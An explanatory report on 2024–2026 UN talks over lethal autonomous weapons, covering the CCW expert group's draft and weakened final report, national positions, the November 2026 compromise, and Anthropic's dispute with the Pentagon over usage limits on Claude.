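States have discussed common rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings on a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), set out elements for a possible instrument but left open whether it would be binding.

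It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still meets the definition if a human set the target's parameters. The munition that searches for troop carriers is therefore covered, even though engineers wrote its target profile and a commander chose the valley to search.

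The draft's most important rule prohibits using a weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as far as international humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of war, requires in that situation. The rule prohibits certain uses rather than a type of weapon, so an army could launch a munition over an empty desert but might have to keep the same model away from a road full of refugees. The phrase "as required by IHL" also leaves governments room to disagree, because a government that thinks existing law requires little foresight can read the ban as adding nothing.

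The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that states should take to ensure it:

- They keep weapons under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethical considerations.
- They make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
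- They prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.
- They make sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself.
- They confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Some of these measures are looser than they appear. The "and/or" would allow a munition that nobody can recall, provided it destroys itself when its time runs out, even though it might hit a civilian truck before then. The draft never prohibits attacks on people outright, although confining weapons to military objects seems to exclude them, since a soldier is not an object.

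Under another provision, states should review any modification that people make between missions if it significantly affects how a weapon identifies and attacks targets. This would matter for the munition that mistook a drilling truck for a rocket launcher, because its supplier retrained the software every month. If a new version changed what the munition recognised, the army would have to check again that it could use the weapon lawfully.

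Under the draft, states and individuals remain responsible for their decisions because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure individual accountability and have effective internal ways to investigate possible violations. They should also provide training, clear instructions and displays that operators can understand. A commander therefore cannot use the machine's decision as an excuse, but an honest mistake does not make anyone guilty. The armed forces would investigate themselves, with no duty to publish their findings.

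### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The December draft did not expressly require weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable. A version that the chair circulated on 5 June 2026 recognised that they should be, but the final report that the group adopted on 4 September contained none of these words. Of the three properties, traceability matters most to victims because it lets investigators reconstruct what a system did.

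At a meeting the following week, delegates described what else had been lost. The transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, was generated by speech-recognition software and is not an official record, but it shows several countries listing the same losses. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives a similar list.

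| Provision in the December draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Ban on using weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Lost, according to Brazil and the ICRC |
| Duty not to make or acquire weapons that nobody could use lawfully | Lost: the chair took it out on 3 September |
| Human intervention before a weapon significantly changes its mission parameters | Lost, according to Norway |
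| Review of significant modifications | Lost, according to Ireland |
| Regard for ethical considerations | Lost, according to Ireland and Human Rights Watch |
| References to design and development | Lost, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Measures against bias | Kept, according to Norway |
| Human responsibility that nobody can transfer to a machine | Kept, according to the ICRC |

The chair explained one of these deletions in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept that states "shall" refrain from making unlawful weapons, because "shall" is treaty language. But "should" might suggest that existing duties were optional, so the chair preferred to leave the point to future negotiations. This was a reasonable way to protect existing law, but the report now gives manufacturers no guidance on this point.

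Switzerland warned on 3 September that any further dilution could jeopardize the whole package, but it joined the consensus despite further dilution. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among those delegations.

Small changes of wording also mattered. The December draft referred to "human judgement and control", but delegates described the final text as requiring "control and human judgment". In its statement *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), delivered three days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both. In the new order, "human" need not apply to "control", so a government could perhaps attribute control to software. Italy added that people may exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly".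 The popular phrase "meaningful human control" had already lost support. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that week on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

The report still contains the first definition of these weapons that all the parties have accepted. Before its adoption, the chair stated for the record that the group understood the definition to depend on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended, according to a United Nations transcript of the session. A drone that its maker advertises as supervised would therefore meet the definition if it can find and attack targets on its own.

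He also distinguished a "specific group of targets" from a class of targets. A particular formation picked out by the people planning an attack is a specific group. If they choose only a category and the weapon selects which objects in it to attack, the weapon falls within the definition. In the earlier example, the brigade sends a drone swarm after a formation of tanks that scouts had identified, so the attack seems to fall outside the definition. If the tanks scatter and the swarm is allowed to attack any tank it finds, it falls within the definition. Ireland and Colombia want the chair's explanation kept in future talks because it is not part of the definition itself.

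### Why governments disagree

The ICRC thinks the general rules of the law of war are not specific enough to guide the people who develop and use these weapons. It told delegates that the September report mostly repeats those rules and was therefore a missed opportunity. In a working paper, the ICRC (2026) asks states to make its proposed limits binding, including the ban on weapons that target people and the restriction to objectives that are military by nature. Georgia Haines, an ICRC legal adviser quoted in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), says such weapons may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or wants to surrender, because they do not understand context as a human does.

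Austria's main argument at the September meeting was that if each country interprets the law for itself, the resulting "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. It also argued that only negotiations with a definite aim, not more discussion, would resolve what the experts had failed to resolve in three years.

Russia agrees that the law of war applies in full and that human control is important, but sees no need for new rules. It finds no convincing argument for preventive restrictions on weapons that might reduce harm to civilians, and it would let each state decide what form human control takes. The possible benefit to civilians is a serious point, as Simpson and Müller's argument about reducing risk shows. But if each state alone decides what control requires, other states cannot easily object that a weapon is under too little human control.

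The United States has consistently opposed both "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, from West Point's Lieber Institute. At the September meeting, it asked for several more years to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. It also suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they comply. Such exchanges could be useful because governments know little about each other's reviews, but a state could leave out embarrassing information.

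Türkiye, which makes and exports armed drones, joined the consensus only after stating how it read the report. In its view, "must" refers only to duties a state already has, and references to human judgment do not require constant direct control. It does not want the report to lead to a binding treaty or to oblige anyone to share source code or training data. If every government read the report this way, it would create no new duties.

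Singapore made the best case for patience. It would like binding rules eventually, but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states most able to build autonomous weapons. The history of landmines is some evidence against this. Frustrated governments left the UN process and agreed the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. According to WGCU, the United States never ratified it but over time stopped deploying the mines and reduced its stockpile. A treaty can therefore influence countries that reject it. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have recently left the convention because they fear Russia, and states that expect an attack may be no more willing to give up autonomous weapons than mines.

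### A large majority and a short mandate

In October 2026, a General Assembly committee voted 163 to five for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The Assembly decides by majority, but its resolutions do not oblige states to negotiate. The CCW's five-yearly review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November, could have started binding talks, but only if no state objected.

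The previous conference, in 2021, also failed to open negotiations. Human Rights Watch says Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for blocking them, and the parties agreed to only ten more days of discussion. This time, governments initially disagreed much more about timing than about the need for talks. Campaigners wanted a protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

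Russia initially held up the formal discussions by refusing to approve the agenda, and asked for tight limits on when the EU and other observers could speak, according to Al Bayan's *الأمم المتحدة تفشل في التوصل إلى حظر ملزم*. The conference rejected that request. Ukraine, which uses more drones than almost any other country, was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

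Delegates reached a compromise early on 21 November. Some had objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years and will recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

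Both reactions are fair. The experts now have to write an instrument instead of listing elements for one. But any party can still block it in 2028, and the states that oppose binding rules gave up very little.

Even a strong protocol would leave out much of the software behind recent strikes. The talks concern weapons that attack without human intervention, not systems like Lavender and Maven, which propose targets for a person to approve. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the agenda was "very narrow" for this reason. Excluding such systems makes agreement easier, but it means the protocol would not apply when an officer approves a name in 20 seconds.

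### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that sells software to an army can set its own limits on how the software is used. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of people in the United States and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop both restrictions.

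Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that the most advanced AI was not yet reliable enough to control a weapon without a human. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He objected to surveillance because American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. In his view, this was legal only because the law had not caught up with what AI can do.

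The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using Claude for either purpose, but it objected to letting a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out. Officials threatened both to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk and to use emergency powers to make it cooperate. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

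On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon formally confirmed the designation in early March. The designation is meant to keep out suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage or spy on military systems, while Anthropic was an American company in an open dispute about contract terms.

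Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures challenged in her court, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 8 April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law while it considered that case. Both orders were interim, and a further ruling followed in August. The cases concern what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms and do not settle whether suppliers should set such terms.

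OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Trump's order. The extracts it published allow its models to be used for all lawful purposes, but not to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. This restriction may exclude very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires appropriate human judgment rather than human approval of each attack. OpenAI answered that the contract fixed the rules as they stood at signing, so later policy changes would not loosen them. It also argued that its models would run only in the cloud, which would keep them out of the weapons.

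### What each wording would permit

The texts differ most clearly when we apply them to two weapons: the munition that searches over a valley for two hours for troop carriers to attack, and a similar one that searches for enemy soldiers.

| Text | Munition that hunts troop carriers | Munition that hunts soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed after senior review, or with a waiver | The same |
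| December 2025 draft | Allowed if the army can anticipate and limit the effects | Not banned, but states should confine weapons to military objects |
| September 2026 report | Allowed under the law of war, with control and human judgment | No separate ban |
| ICRC proposal | Allowed if predictable and used within strict limits | Banned |
| Anthropic's terms | Claude may not control it | Claude may not control it |
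| "Any lawful use" | Allowed if the law allows it | Allowed if the law allows it |

Anthropic's terms are the strictest here, but they apply only to Claude. An army could run either munition on another company's software or on simple recognition software that doesn't need a language model.

The rules on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance are also narrower than they sound. Claude reportedly helped to rank targets in Iran, but humans approved the strikes, so this would not have broken the rule on fully autonomous weapons. The surveillance rule protects people in the United States, so it would not have covered the Pakistanis whose phone records SKYNET searched or the residents of Gaza whom Lavender scored.

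### Who should draw the limits

The Pentagon's position rests partly on democratic principle. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or withhold funding, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. Armies don't normally let a missile's manufacturer choose its targets, and a company sees little of the intelligence behind an operation. If each supplier wrote its own rules, a commander might find during a battle that one program would process a target and another would not.

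The maker of a missile specifies the temperatures and ranges at which it works, and Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about technical limits of this kind. Engineers who have watched a model fail are well placed to know what it cannot do safely. A supplier that stays silent about a known weakness deserves part of the blame if people die. Buyers who dislike a restriction can look for another supplier, as the Pentagon did, so a refusal to sell does not prevent an elected government from acting. But a government that can punish a supplier for refusing also discourages other suppliers from warning it.

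The restriction on surveillance is harder to defend on engineering grounds, since the software might do the job very well. A legislature should decide how much a state may know about its citizens. Amodei replied, in effect, that Congress had not yet decided and that his company should not help in the meantime. That is a good reason for a company to decline a job, but relying on its refusal is a poor permanent arrangement, because the next chief executive could change the terms. The people under surveillance have no rights under the contract and may never learn what it contains.

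A law like Slotkin's would deal with several of these problems, because it would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and Congress would have to debate it in public. Companies would still need to report what their systems cannot do reliably, and officials would need to check how soldiers use them, since a supplier often cannot see inside a classified network. Such a law would not bind Russia or China, which is why the ICRC and Austria want a treaty as well.
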